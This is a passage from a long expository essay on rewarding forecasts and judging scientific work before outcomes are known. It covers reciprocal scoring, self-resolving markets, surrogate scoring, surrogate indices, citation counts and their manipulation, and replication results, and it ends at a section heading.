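Peer prediction lets a sponsor pay forecasters long before a question resolves, by comparing their reports with other people's. If the answer will arrive in 2060, a sponsor can question two groups today and pay each person within weeks, based on how their forecast compares with the other group's. Nobody has to tie up money for decades or trust that the sponsor will still exist. But people may find it easier to agree than to find out what is true, so a workable scheme has to pay more for careful, honest forecasts than for lazy agreement.

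### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, a sponsor recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into separate groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) designed the method for questions whose answers nobody can check for decades, or ever.

They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write down 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same number. Whichever number they all give, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, because they would lose the prize. Economists call this an equilibrium, and two of the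 three equilibria here, 0 and 100 million, are poor forecasts.

Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the game does, even if they don't know who. Answers of 0 and 100 million can no longer match hers, so the other two can win only by doing the modelling too. This requires that the prize be worth the effort and that all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, and the second is a strong assumption for a question about the next century.

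The argument also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. If a sponsor instead pays by distance from the median of a dozen people, one diligent member hardly moves that median when the other eleven answer 0. This practical version therefore needs most of each group to be diligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that skilled forecasters who expect weak answers from the others will give weak answers themselves, so all of them must be skilled and know that the others are too. Two friends in different groups could also agree on a number beforehand. Karger and colleagues would make this harder by keeping the groups anonymous and using more than two groups.

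### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast the answers to ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. All the answers were known in under four weeks. Everyone received $5 and was randomly assigned to a group, which determined how they could win one of several $100 prizes. One group competed to predict the real outcomes most accurately. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the control group, a random draw decided who won.

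| | Scored against outcomes | Scored against superforecasters | Random prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 423 | 428 | 433 |
| Median standardised error, central estimates | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Median standardised error, full distributions | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| Median minutes spent | 41.5 | 43.8 | 37.1 |

Errors are given relative to the control group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation, and lower is better. On central estimates, the forecasters scored against outcomes and those scored against superforecasters did practically equally well, and both groups beat the control group. On full distributions, where people also had to say how uncertain they were, those scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than those scored against outcomes.

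But the second group was predicting superforecasters who were competing for their own accuracy prizes, not a group like itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, therefore describes the set-up as closer to proxy scoring, in which a sponsor applies an ordinary scoring rule to a stand-in for the outcome. The experiment shows that people will work as hard to predict a trustworthy panel's forecasts as to predict the outcome itself, but not whether two groups would stay accurate if neither was ever scored against actual outcomes.

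The second test did use two groups that predicted each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from Covid-19 and how far 13 policies or bundles of policies would reduce them. The teams had no contact, yet their estimates of the policies' effects in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Those estimates can't be checked, because nobody can observe what a policy would have done, but the forecasts of total deaths can. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the real figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and about 317,000 people died in the first nine months alone. The 2020 toll was close to their 75th-percentile forecast, so it was not a great surprise, but agreement between the teams did not prevent a large shared error.

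Most of them seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes reported something else.

### A market that settles on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome at all. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and replace the current probability with their own. After each forecast the market stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the probability from q₀ to q₁ receives, if the last forecast is r,

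payment = r × ln(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

- If the last forecast is 0.8, the payment is 0.8 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.269 − 0.102 = 0.167.
- If the last forecast is 0.5, it is 0.5 × ln 1.4 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 = 0.168 − 0.255 = −0.087.

At $100 a unit, the trader gains $16.70 or loses $8.70. The move breaks even if the last forecast is about 0.60.

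The last few traders receive a flat fee, because too few people come after them to judge their forecasts fairly. A sponsor who wants an average of 40 scored traders and 10 on the flat fee would set the chance of stopping after each trader at 1 in 50. Each trader would then have about an 18% chance of receiving the flat fee.

Suppose a trader has weighed all the available evidence and believes the outcome is 70% likely. Later evidence may move the last forecast up to 90% or down to 50%, but the trader should expect it to average 70%, because anyone who expected it to end higher would already have a reason to believe more than 70%. The formula pays the most, on average, for reporting the expected last forecast, so the trader does best by honestly reporting 70%.

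That reasoning fails if traders can profit by misleading those who follow. From a starting forecast of 50%, a trader who forecasts 95% earns 0.495 if the last forecast is also 95%, while a match at 70% earns only 0.082, so every trader has a reason to want later traders to be overconfident. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive shrinks as more traders with information of their own arrive. Suppose each trader has a private clue that is right 72% of the time. By their formula, a false report could shift the expected last forecast by at most about 6 percentage points if 20 traders follow, and by less than 1 point if 40 do.

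The proof assumes that traders are rational and care only about their average payment. They must have started from the same probability before receiving their private information, and must all know this. Their information must be independent given the true answer, so one trader's mistake makes another's no more likely. Each must know something useful, and enough traders must follow. Under these conditions, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that a trader who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. A trader who just repeats the current forecast earns nothing, because they have not moved it.

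The proofs for ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions, but when those assumptions fail, bad forecasts still score poorly against the real outcome. The assumption that forecasters share a starting point is also least plausible where opinion about a field's future is divided. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their design on people, but they call for such tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reports that experiments have found self-resolving markets to be as accurate as ordinary ones or slightly less so.

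### Correcting a noisy stand-in

In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a programme to estimate how likely thousands of published social science claims were to replicate when tested with new data. Only about 5% of the claims would be tested, and the results would take a year. To reward its forecasters sooner, a project called Replication Markets paid monthly prizes using a surrogate scoring rule, which builds a stand-in for each outcome from other people's forecasts and then corrects for the stand-in's errors (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, *Replication Markets*, 2020).

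Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, worked out the correction. Let e₀ be the chance that the stand-in shows success for a claim that would really fail, and e₁ the chance that it shows failure for a claim that would really succeed. S(p, 1) is the ordinary score for a forecast p if the claim succeeds, and S(p, 0) the score if it fails. When the stand-in shows success, the forecaster receives

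score = [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

When it shows failure, 0 and 1 change places in the top line.

A forecast of 70%, scored as 1 minus the Brier penalty, earns 0.91 if the claim succeeds and 0.51 if it fails. In this example, e₀ is 20% and e₁ is 10%.

- If the stand-in shows success, the score is (0.8 × 0.91 − 0.1 × 0.51) / 0.7 = 0.967.
- If the stand-in shows failure, the score is (0.9 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.91) / 0.7 = 0.396.

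For a claim that would succeed, the stand-in is right 90% of the time, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.396 = 0.91, the same as the real outcome would have given. For a claim that would fail, the average is 0.51, which also matches the score from the real outcome. Proxy scoring lacks this correction, so it needs a stand-in that is already unbiased, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains.

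The correction makes individual scores noisier. If both error rates were 45%, the same forecast would score 2.71 or −1.29 depending on the stand-in, so judging a forecaster reliably would require averaging scores over many questions.

Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree. Suppose 60% of claims would replicate, and that forecasters say "yes" to 80% of those and to 30% of the rest. They then say "yes" 60% of the time overall. Two forecasters picked at random both say "yes" to the same claim 42% of the time, and three do so 31.8% of the time. If they were guessing, these figures would be 36% and 21.6%. The extra agreement shows they know something, and the three observed rates are enough to work out the error rates. The sponsor also has to know whether more than half the claims are true, because a crowd that swapped every "yes" and "no" would agree just as often.

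When Liu and Chen compared the method with known answers, in seven sets of human judgements and a forecasting competition, its scores came close to those based on the real outcomes. The evidence from the DARPA programme is weaker. In an opening survey, 226 forecasters estimated replication rates for different fields and periods, with $960 in prizes awarded by surrogate scoring (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). The forecasts, combined using these scores, had a correlation of 0.935 with prices in a separate prediction market, but a plain average had a correlation of 0.957. There were only 12 questions, and most of the traders had also taken the survey, so the agreement cannot show that either the survey or the market was accurate. The prompt prizes did seem to keep forecasters interested, since Liu and colleagues saw participation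 rise after the prizes began.

### The existential risk tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggested using skill at predicting other people as a possible early sign of accuracy on questions that resolve too slowly to reveal who is right. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and predicted one another's estimates. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for accurately predicting others' estimates and a plan to compare these predictions with accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

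People who predicted their peers' forecasts well gave much lower estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood the opposing arguments and been right not to be persuaded. The gap could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, which leads to larger errors when their own views are unusual. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That makes them poor judges of opinion, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

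By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of all forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

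The summary compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but not good and bad predictors of their peers. It reports that accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. So the short-run results so far support neither the low extinction estimates of people who predicted their peers well nor the high estimates of those who predicted them badly. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

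Elsewhere, skill at predicting the crowd does seem informative. *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the blog Telling the Future, reports that scoring people on their predictions of the crowd identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. That makes sense where the crowd is usually about right, as it often is on short-term questions, but these scores are less reliable where the crowd has never had its mistakes corrected.

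### A correct view that nobody else shares

One of the tournament's AI questions shows what a sponsor gives up by paying for agreement. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability in 2022. In a hypothetical case, another forecaster had given it 60%, and a sponsor pays $100 minus $100 times the squared difference between the forecast and the value used to settle the question.

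| Forecast | Payment against the real outcome | Payment against a peer median of 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $84 | $67 |
| 2.3% | $5 | $100 |

Under peer scoring, a forecaster who foresaw the result would have earned more by hiding it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, in which a forecaster has read an obscure article that the other group may have missed. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. This works for facts that a diligent stranger could find, but not for an unusual judgement about facts that everyone already has. Two panels of eminent physicists in 1970 could have read everything relevant to Clauser's experiment and still agreed that it was a waste of time.

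A self-resolving market gives an unusual view a better chance, because later traders see it and can change their minds. Suppose a trader moves a probability from 2% to 60%. The trader earns 1.68 if the last forecast is also 60%, and loses 0.81 if it has returned to 2%. The move is therefore worthwhile only if the trader has at least about a one-in-three chance of persuading the others before the market stops. In theory, rational traders infer that anyone who makes such a move must know something, but real traders may think it is a mistake.

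Two proposals would let traders explain their forecasts. *Evidence Markets* (2026) has them submit evidence with their forecasts and adjusts payments to the quality of the evidence gathered so far. In *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), participants trade with equal amounts of play money and share what they know in a chat. When trading ends, a random draw settles the question, with a chance of "yes" equal to the final price, and the sponsor gives out real rewards in proportion to each person's winnings. Both should help traders who can produce convincing evidence now, but for research with delayed recognition, that evidence may be an application that nobody will invent for thirty years. A funder could use peer scoring to get a careful account of what well-informed people currently believe, but would need another way to reward foresight beyond that.

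### When the forecasters are copies of one AI model

AI models could supply thousands of forecasts at little cost, which would solve the difficulty of recruiting enough people. But peer prediction treats agreement as a sign of knowledge, and copies of a model may agree because they share the same mistake. Models from different companies may also share errors if they were trained on much the same text.

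How much confidence the forecasters' agreement justifies depends heavily on whether their evidence is independent. Suppose ten forecasters start from even odds, each receives a clue that is right 70% of the time, and all ten clues say "yes". If the clues are independent, the odds in favour are (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, but if the forecasters are copies that have read the same clue in the same way, the odds are only 7 to 3. A self-resolving market filled with such copies could therefore stop at almost 100% when the evidence justifies 70%, and it would pay the early traders for moving the price towards that figure.

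Under reciprocal scoring, two groups of copies could match each other's medians almost perfectly without doing any useful work. Anonymity would not prevent this, because the copies would not need to communicate. Adding a diligent copy would not help either if its work led it to the same mistake as the others.

Surrogate scoring fails less visibly. If all forecasters give one fixed answer, such as "yes", to every question, Liu and Chen's method detects that the reports carry no information and pays nothing. But copies of a model can say "yes" to some claims and "no" to others while always agreeing with each other. Two or three copies then all say "yes" exactly as often as one does. If the sponsor knows only that most claims are true, the method's equations give error rates of zero. The sponsor ends up scoring everyone against the model's opinion as though it were fact, and a human expert who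 notices a mistake by the model loses money for reporting it.

Maresca's simulated markets avoided most of this difficulty because each GPT-5.2 trader received its own random evidence. Copies of a model forecasting the value of a real discovery would mostly read the same papers. A sponsor could give them different documents or use models with different training, but neither step would remove an error found throughout the literature. People share errors too, as the tournament's forecasts of AI progress show, but a varied group of people at least has different training and experience.

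A sponsor could measure how much the models' errors overlap by including some questions that will resolve within weeks and counting how often the models are wrong together. If they nearly always err together, a thousand reports deserve little more weight than one. But low overlap on short-term questions would be only modest reassurance about long-term ones, because the models might still share assumptions about the distant future that short-term questions don't test.

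## When can early citations stand in for later value?

A university can judge a paper by what other researchers have done with it so far, instead of asking forecasters what it will be worth. Citation counts are the usual measure because they cost little to collect and start to accumulate within a year or two. Whether they can replace a judgment that takes decades depends on conditions that medical statisticians worked out for drug trials.

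### When an early measure is enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a test for replacing a late outcome, such as death, with an early one, such as the size of a tumour. Once a doctor knows a patient's early measure, learning which treatment the patient received should tell the doctor nothing more about the late outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the early measure and Y for the late outcome:

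P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating early measures, explains that the early measure must also predict the outcome. An early measure that passes the test is a valid surrogate.

A strong correlation between early citations and later value is not enough to let one stand in for the other. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo to test whether they also saved lives. It used patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked on the early measure. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared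 with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

The drugs evidently affected survival in some way that a count of heartbeats did not capture. Two patients with equally steady hearts had different chances of survival if only one was on the drug, so the heartbeat count failed Prentice's test.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a proxy can also fail because something hidden influences both it and the outcome. Papers from a famous laboratory may get more early citations and later win more prizes, partly because the laboratory is famous. An unknown author who reaches the same early count by advertising a paper should not expect to win as many prizes.

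### Combining several early measures

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. They find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures, using older records that contain both. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment, where only the early measures exist so far. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

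Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older records, the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The method assumes that treatment is random, at least among people with similar backgrounds, and that the early measures together pass Prentice's test. It also assumes that the same early results lead to the same outcome, on average, in the older records and the new experiment.

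Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients that began in California in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had shown that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They tried to estimate that effect using only Riverside's early results and records from three other places, which they used to link early results with later ones.

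| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far, in percentage points | Long-term effect estimated with the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index came close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given nearly double that figure, because the programme helped most at the start.

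But an official in the 1980s would not have known that six quarters were enough. With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so the official could not have told from the statistics that the real effect was almost six times as large. The test was also a little easier than it looks, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average they were meant to predict.

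The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues checked them against the full data, the six-quarter measures passed Prentice's test. The records from the other places differed from Riverside's by more than chance would explain, but the estimate was still good. Without Prentice's assumption, the same six quarters of data would have fit any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

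Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. Such a library for science would need a late measure of value to check the early ones against, perhaps the historians' rankings that Robin Hanson proposes. Most citation studies use later citations instead. These studies can show whether early attention predicts later attention, but a citation records only that another author mentioned a paper, and authors sometimes keep citing claims that have failed to replicate.

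### From early citations to later ones

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of how a paper's citations accumulate. It assumes that papers with many citations attract more, that the novelty of any paper fades, and that some papers appeal to other researchers more than others do. The total number of citations after t years is

c(t) = 30 × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1]

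where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model describes each paper with three numbers:

- Fitness, λ, is the strength of other researchers' response. It alone determines the eventual total, 30 × (exp(λ) − 1).
- Immediacy, μ, sets how long the paper takes to collect most of its citations. A higher number means a longer wait.
- Longevity, σ, sets how slowly the citations tail off.

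Two invented papers show why a simple count can mislead. Both have a longevity of 1.

| | Fitness | Immediacy | Citations after 5 years | Citations in year 5 alone | Citations after 30 years | Eventual citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Paper B | 2 | 3.0 | 5 | 2 | 81 | 192 |

After five years the two papers have the same number of citations, so only the change in their citation rates over time can distinguish them. New citations to A have almost stopped, while B is being cited at an increasing rate. With numbers this small, though, one or two citations more or fewer could hide the difference.

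Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and calculated a likely range for each paper's total after 30 years. The actual total fell within the range for 93.5% of them. Three older growth models did far worse, badly underestimating the totals for more than half of the papers. Still, most papers collect few citations, so many of the successes were probably correct predictions of low totals.

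The main criticism came from Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), led by a different Wang. In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, they repeated the analysis and got unreasonable values for 14.75% of the papers, with fitness above 10 and immediacy above 5. A fitness of 10 implies about 660,000 eventual citations. An immediacy of 5, with time in years, implies that most of a paper's citations would take roughly 150 years to arrive. They concluded that a paper's short-term citations, used directly, predicted its long-term citations better than the model did.

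*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributes these errors to overfitting. With three adjustable parameters, the model can closely fit a few noisy years of data and still produce a wildly wrong forecast. Standard techniques that discourage extreme parameter values prevent this, and the reply reports that the model predicts better than short-term citations even without them. The two sides disagree about a factual question, which method predicts better, so a funder would be wise to compare both on papers from its own field before relying on either.

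Neither method helps much with the papers that matter most. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early and late citations are correlated for most papers but not for those with the highest long-term totals. They also acknowledge that their model cannot account for delayed recognition. Their example is Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, which became heavily cited four decades later, when network science emerged.

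Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, studied the same difficulty in 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968. The papers with the most citations after 50 years had not stood out in their first ten years. A method can therefore be right about more than nine papers in ten and still be of little use to a prize committee, because the papers it gets wrong are the ones the committee is looking for.

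Forecasts about people look much more accurate than forecasts about papers. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, predicted scientists' h-indices five years ahead and accounted for 92% of the variation between them. But an h-index can never fall, so a forecast that merely repeats today's figure will look good. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, studied 762 careers and warned that this makes such forecasts seem much better than they are. An h-index in five years largely reflects work a candidate has already done, so predicting it is of little help to a hiring committee that wants to know what the candidate will do next.

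### Why novel papers start slowly

Early citation counts do more harm if they consistently undervalue one kind of work than if their errors are random, because everyone then has a reason to avoid that work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found such a bias against novel work in the citation records of more than a million articles from 2001.

The study measured each article's novelty by counting the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together. Pairs of journals from distant areas of research counted for more. Only 11% of articles contained a new pair, and the study called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

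Highly novel articles were less likely than similar conventional ones to be among the most cited 1% in their field during the first three years. They became more likely from the fourth year on, and after 14 years their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to become more likely than conventional ones to reach the top 1%. A 40% increase in the odds is a small absolute difference. If a conventional article has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

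Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also compared articles with equal numbers of citations. The highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by another article that itself became a big hit. Even after 14 years, then, citations fail something close to Prentice's test, because an article's novelty gives information about its influence that its citation count does not.

Novel articles, like the sleeping beauties with the highest beauty coefficients, owed their success mainly to readers in other fields. The novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors that were 18% lower, so a committee that judged articles by their journals would have undervalued them too.

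The measure of novelty is crude. A physicist with a revolutionary argument scores zero if they cite only the usual physics journals, and an author who cites an unrelated journal for no good reason can score well. That makes the pattern harder to interpret, but a department that counts only the first two or three years of citations is still likely to penalise people who combine distant fields.

Impact factors have a similar problem with slow work, because they count only citations from the first two years or so after publication. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Yet Wang, Song and Barabási's model predicts that a typical *Cell* paper from 2005 would eventually collect 573 citations, compared with 366 for one from 1996. The newer papers took about four years, rather than 2.4, to gather the bulk of their citations, so more of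 the citations came too late to count.

### What happens when citations earn rewards

All of these studies only observe citations. Once a university pays for citations, people have a reason to get them by any means, and citations may no longer indicate value as they did before. This is Goodhart's law, and it applies equally to AI systems that developers train to write highly cited papers.

Suppose 100 papers a year reach 20 citations within three years, and 30 of them later prove important. A university then begins to promote people for reaching 20, and another 100 papers reach it through bought citations. If 5 of the new papers are important, the share of important papers among those with at least 20 citations falls from 30% to 17.5%, even though the quality of the original 100 hasn't changed.

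Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. In records from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A company that uses clicks to choose its next advertisement may then pick clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, because it is harder to raise both without interesting anyone in the product. A funder could likewise look at who cites a paper and what they use it for, though a determined cheat can fake several measures at once.

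Citation counts are cheap to fake. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues surveyed academics at the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Most respondents considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those relied mainly on Google Scholar, a free search engine that also counts citations. The researchers then invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 articles under that name, and paid a company for 50 citations, which arrived within weeks.

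They also examined five real profiles with suspicious records. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one author. On average, 96% of the five authors' citations in their peak year were missing from Scopus, a database that screens the journals it covers, compared with 43% for similar authors with ordinary records. A committee could catch crude manipulation like this by checking a second database.

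By May 2025, Google Scholar had apparently done nothing to stop citation manipulation, according to Richardson (2025) in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*. Almost a year earlier, a cat called Larry had become the site's most highly cited cat. ALPSP, a publishers' association, reports in *Citation manipulation is on the rise* that paper mills, companies that sell fake research papers, have begun to offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

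Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues investigated a citation-farming operation in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) after one of them found their own name on a nonsensical paper. They collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a website where scientists share their work, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had 436 citations on the site, 224 of them from these groups. The researchers captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the references they missed.

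A citation from a fake paper does not prove that the researcher cited paid for it. Erdoğan and colleagues note that sellers may cite innocent authors to make a reference list look natural. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the people who gained most from a set of fake preprints denied involvement and said they had alerted publishers themselves. If universities punished everyone who received suspicious citations, a researcher could buy some to get a rival punished.

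Manipulation does the most harm to early citation counts. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* points out that a very rapid rise in a young scientist's citations may reflect either outstanding work or cheating. Other researchers would usually find out which over 20 years, but a committee that has to decide after three years can't tell from the citation counts alone.

### How AI-written papers change the count

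Authors who use AI honestly can also change what a citation count means, because language models sometimes invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors and gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

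By August 2025, references to papers that do not exist made up between 0.2% and 1.9% of all references, depending on the collection. These invented references usually add nothing to a real paper's count, so their direct effect on citation counts is small. The real references that AI suggests may matter more. Real scientists named in invented references had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in papers that contained invented ones also favoured prominent scientists. Zhao and colleagues call this second finding suggestive, since they could not see which references came from a model and careless authors may prefer famous names anyway.

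If AI tools do steer authors towards well-known work, neglected papers will be even less likely to get their first citations. Any formula based on older records would also become less reliable, because authors would no longer choose references as they used to. In surrogate index terms, the new papers would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

Citation counts also depend on how many papers a field publishes. If AI doubles a field's output and each paper still has 30 references, the total number of citations doubles. Twenty citations in 2027 would then be a weaker sign of interest than twenty in 2017.

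*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared papers over equal periods after publication and found that those written with AI help collected early citations no more slowly than others. Citation counts alone cannot show whether the help made the papers no worse or made them worse in ways that citing authors did not notice.

### Where citation counts remain useful

Citations are more reliable for judging large groups of papers than single papers. If the errors for individual papers are random and independent, the average over 100 papers typically has an error one-tenth as large. A funder can therefore learn something by comparing citations from two large grant programmes, even if it would often be wrong about any one paper. The comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with other scientists used citations in this way.

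Averaging citations across papers does not remove an error that the papers share. If a programme supports mainly novel work, citation counts after three years will undervalue most of its papers, and adding more of them will only make the wrong average look more precise. A few very highly cited papers can also dominate an average. Counting the papers that reach the top tenth of their field by citations avoids this, but it gives a revolutionary paper no more credit than a merely successful one.

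Comparisons should also allow for field and year, which can be done by dividing each paper's citations by the average for similar papers. A mathematics paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 4, while a cell biology paper with 30 scores only 1, the level of a typical paper, if its average is 30. This also corrects for a general rise in citations as AI increases output. It works less well for a paper that belongs to no single field, or whose readers will mostly come from outside its author's field.

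Longer citation windows correct much of the bias against novelty, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan recommend using several windows instead of only the standard two or three years. But moderately novel papers need nine years, which is longer than most researchers can wait for a permanent job. Long windows are therefore better suited to reviewing a funding programme than to making hiring decisions.

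None of these adjustments makes it safe to rank a single unusual paper early. In 1970, even a committee that corrected the citation count of Bell's paper for field and year could not have distinguished it from hundreds of other little-cited papers that physicists would soon forget.

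## What does a replication attempt reveal, and how soon?

Unlike a citation count, a replication attempt can show whether a published claim holds in new data, but not whether the claim matters. The experiments that confirmed Clauser's result, for example, did not indicate that entanglement would be useful. A payer who rewards successful replications is therefore paying for reliability, and has to judge importance in some other way.

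### The SCORE programme

DARPA paid for the Replication Markets forecasts through a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. Its researchers collected claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education and other social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate claims from 164 of these papers.

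A replication usually counts as successful if the new result is statistically significant and points the same way as the original. About 49% of the papers met this criterion. In roughly another 10%, the new result was significant but pointed the other way. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely even without bad practice, because the programme tested only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to report a positive result.

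Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original evidence a second time. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18. The replication succeeds by the usual criterion because the interval excludes zero, but fails by the stricter one because it also excludes 0.25. A sponsor who plans to pay based on the result has to choose the criterion in advance, and that choice can determine whether the replication counts as a success.

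A single replication result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The replications were large enough that most would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size, but they could have missed a much smaller one. Circumstances change too. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and a failure might only mean that they chose wrongly. A success can also mislead, because a faulty questionnaire may produce the same wrong result twice.

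### Seven to seventeen years

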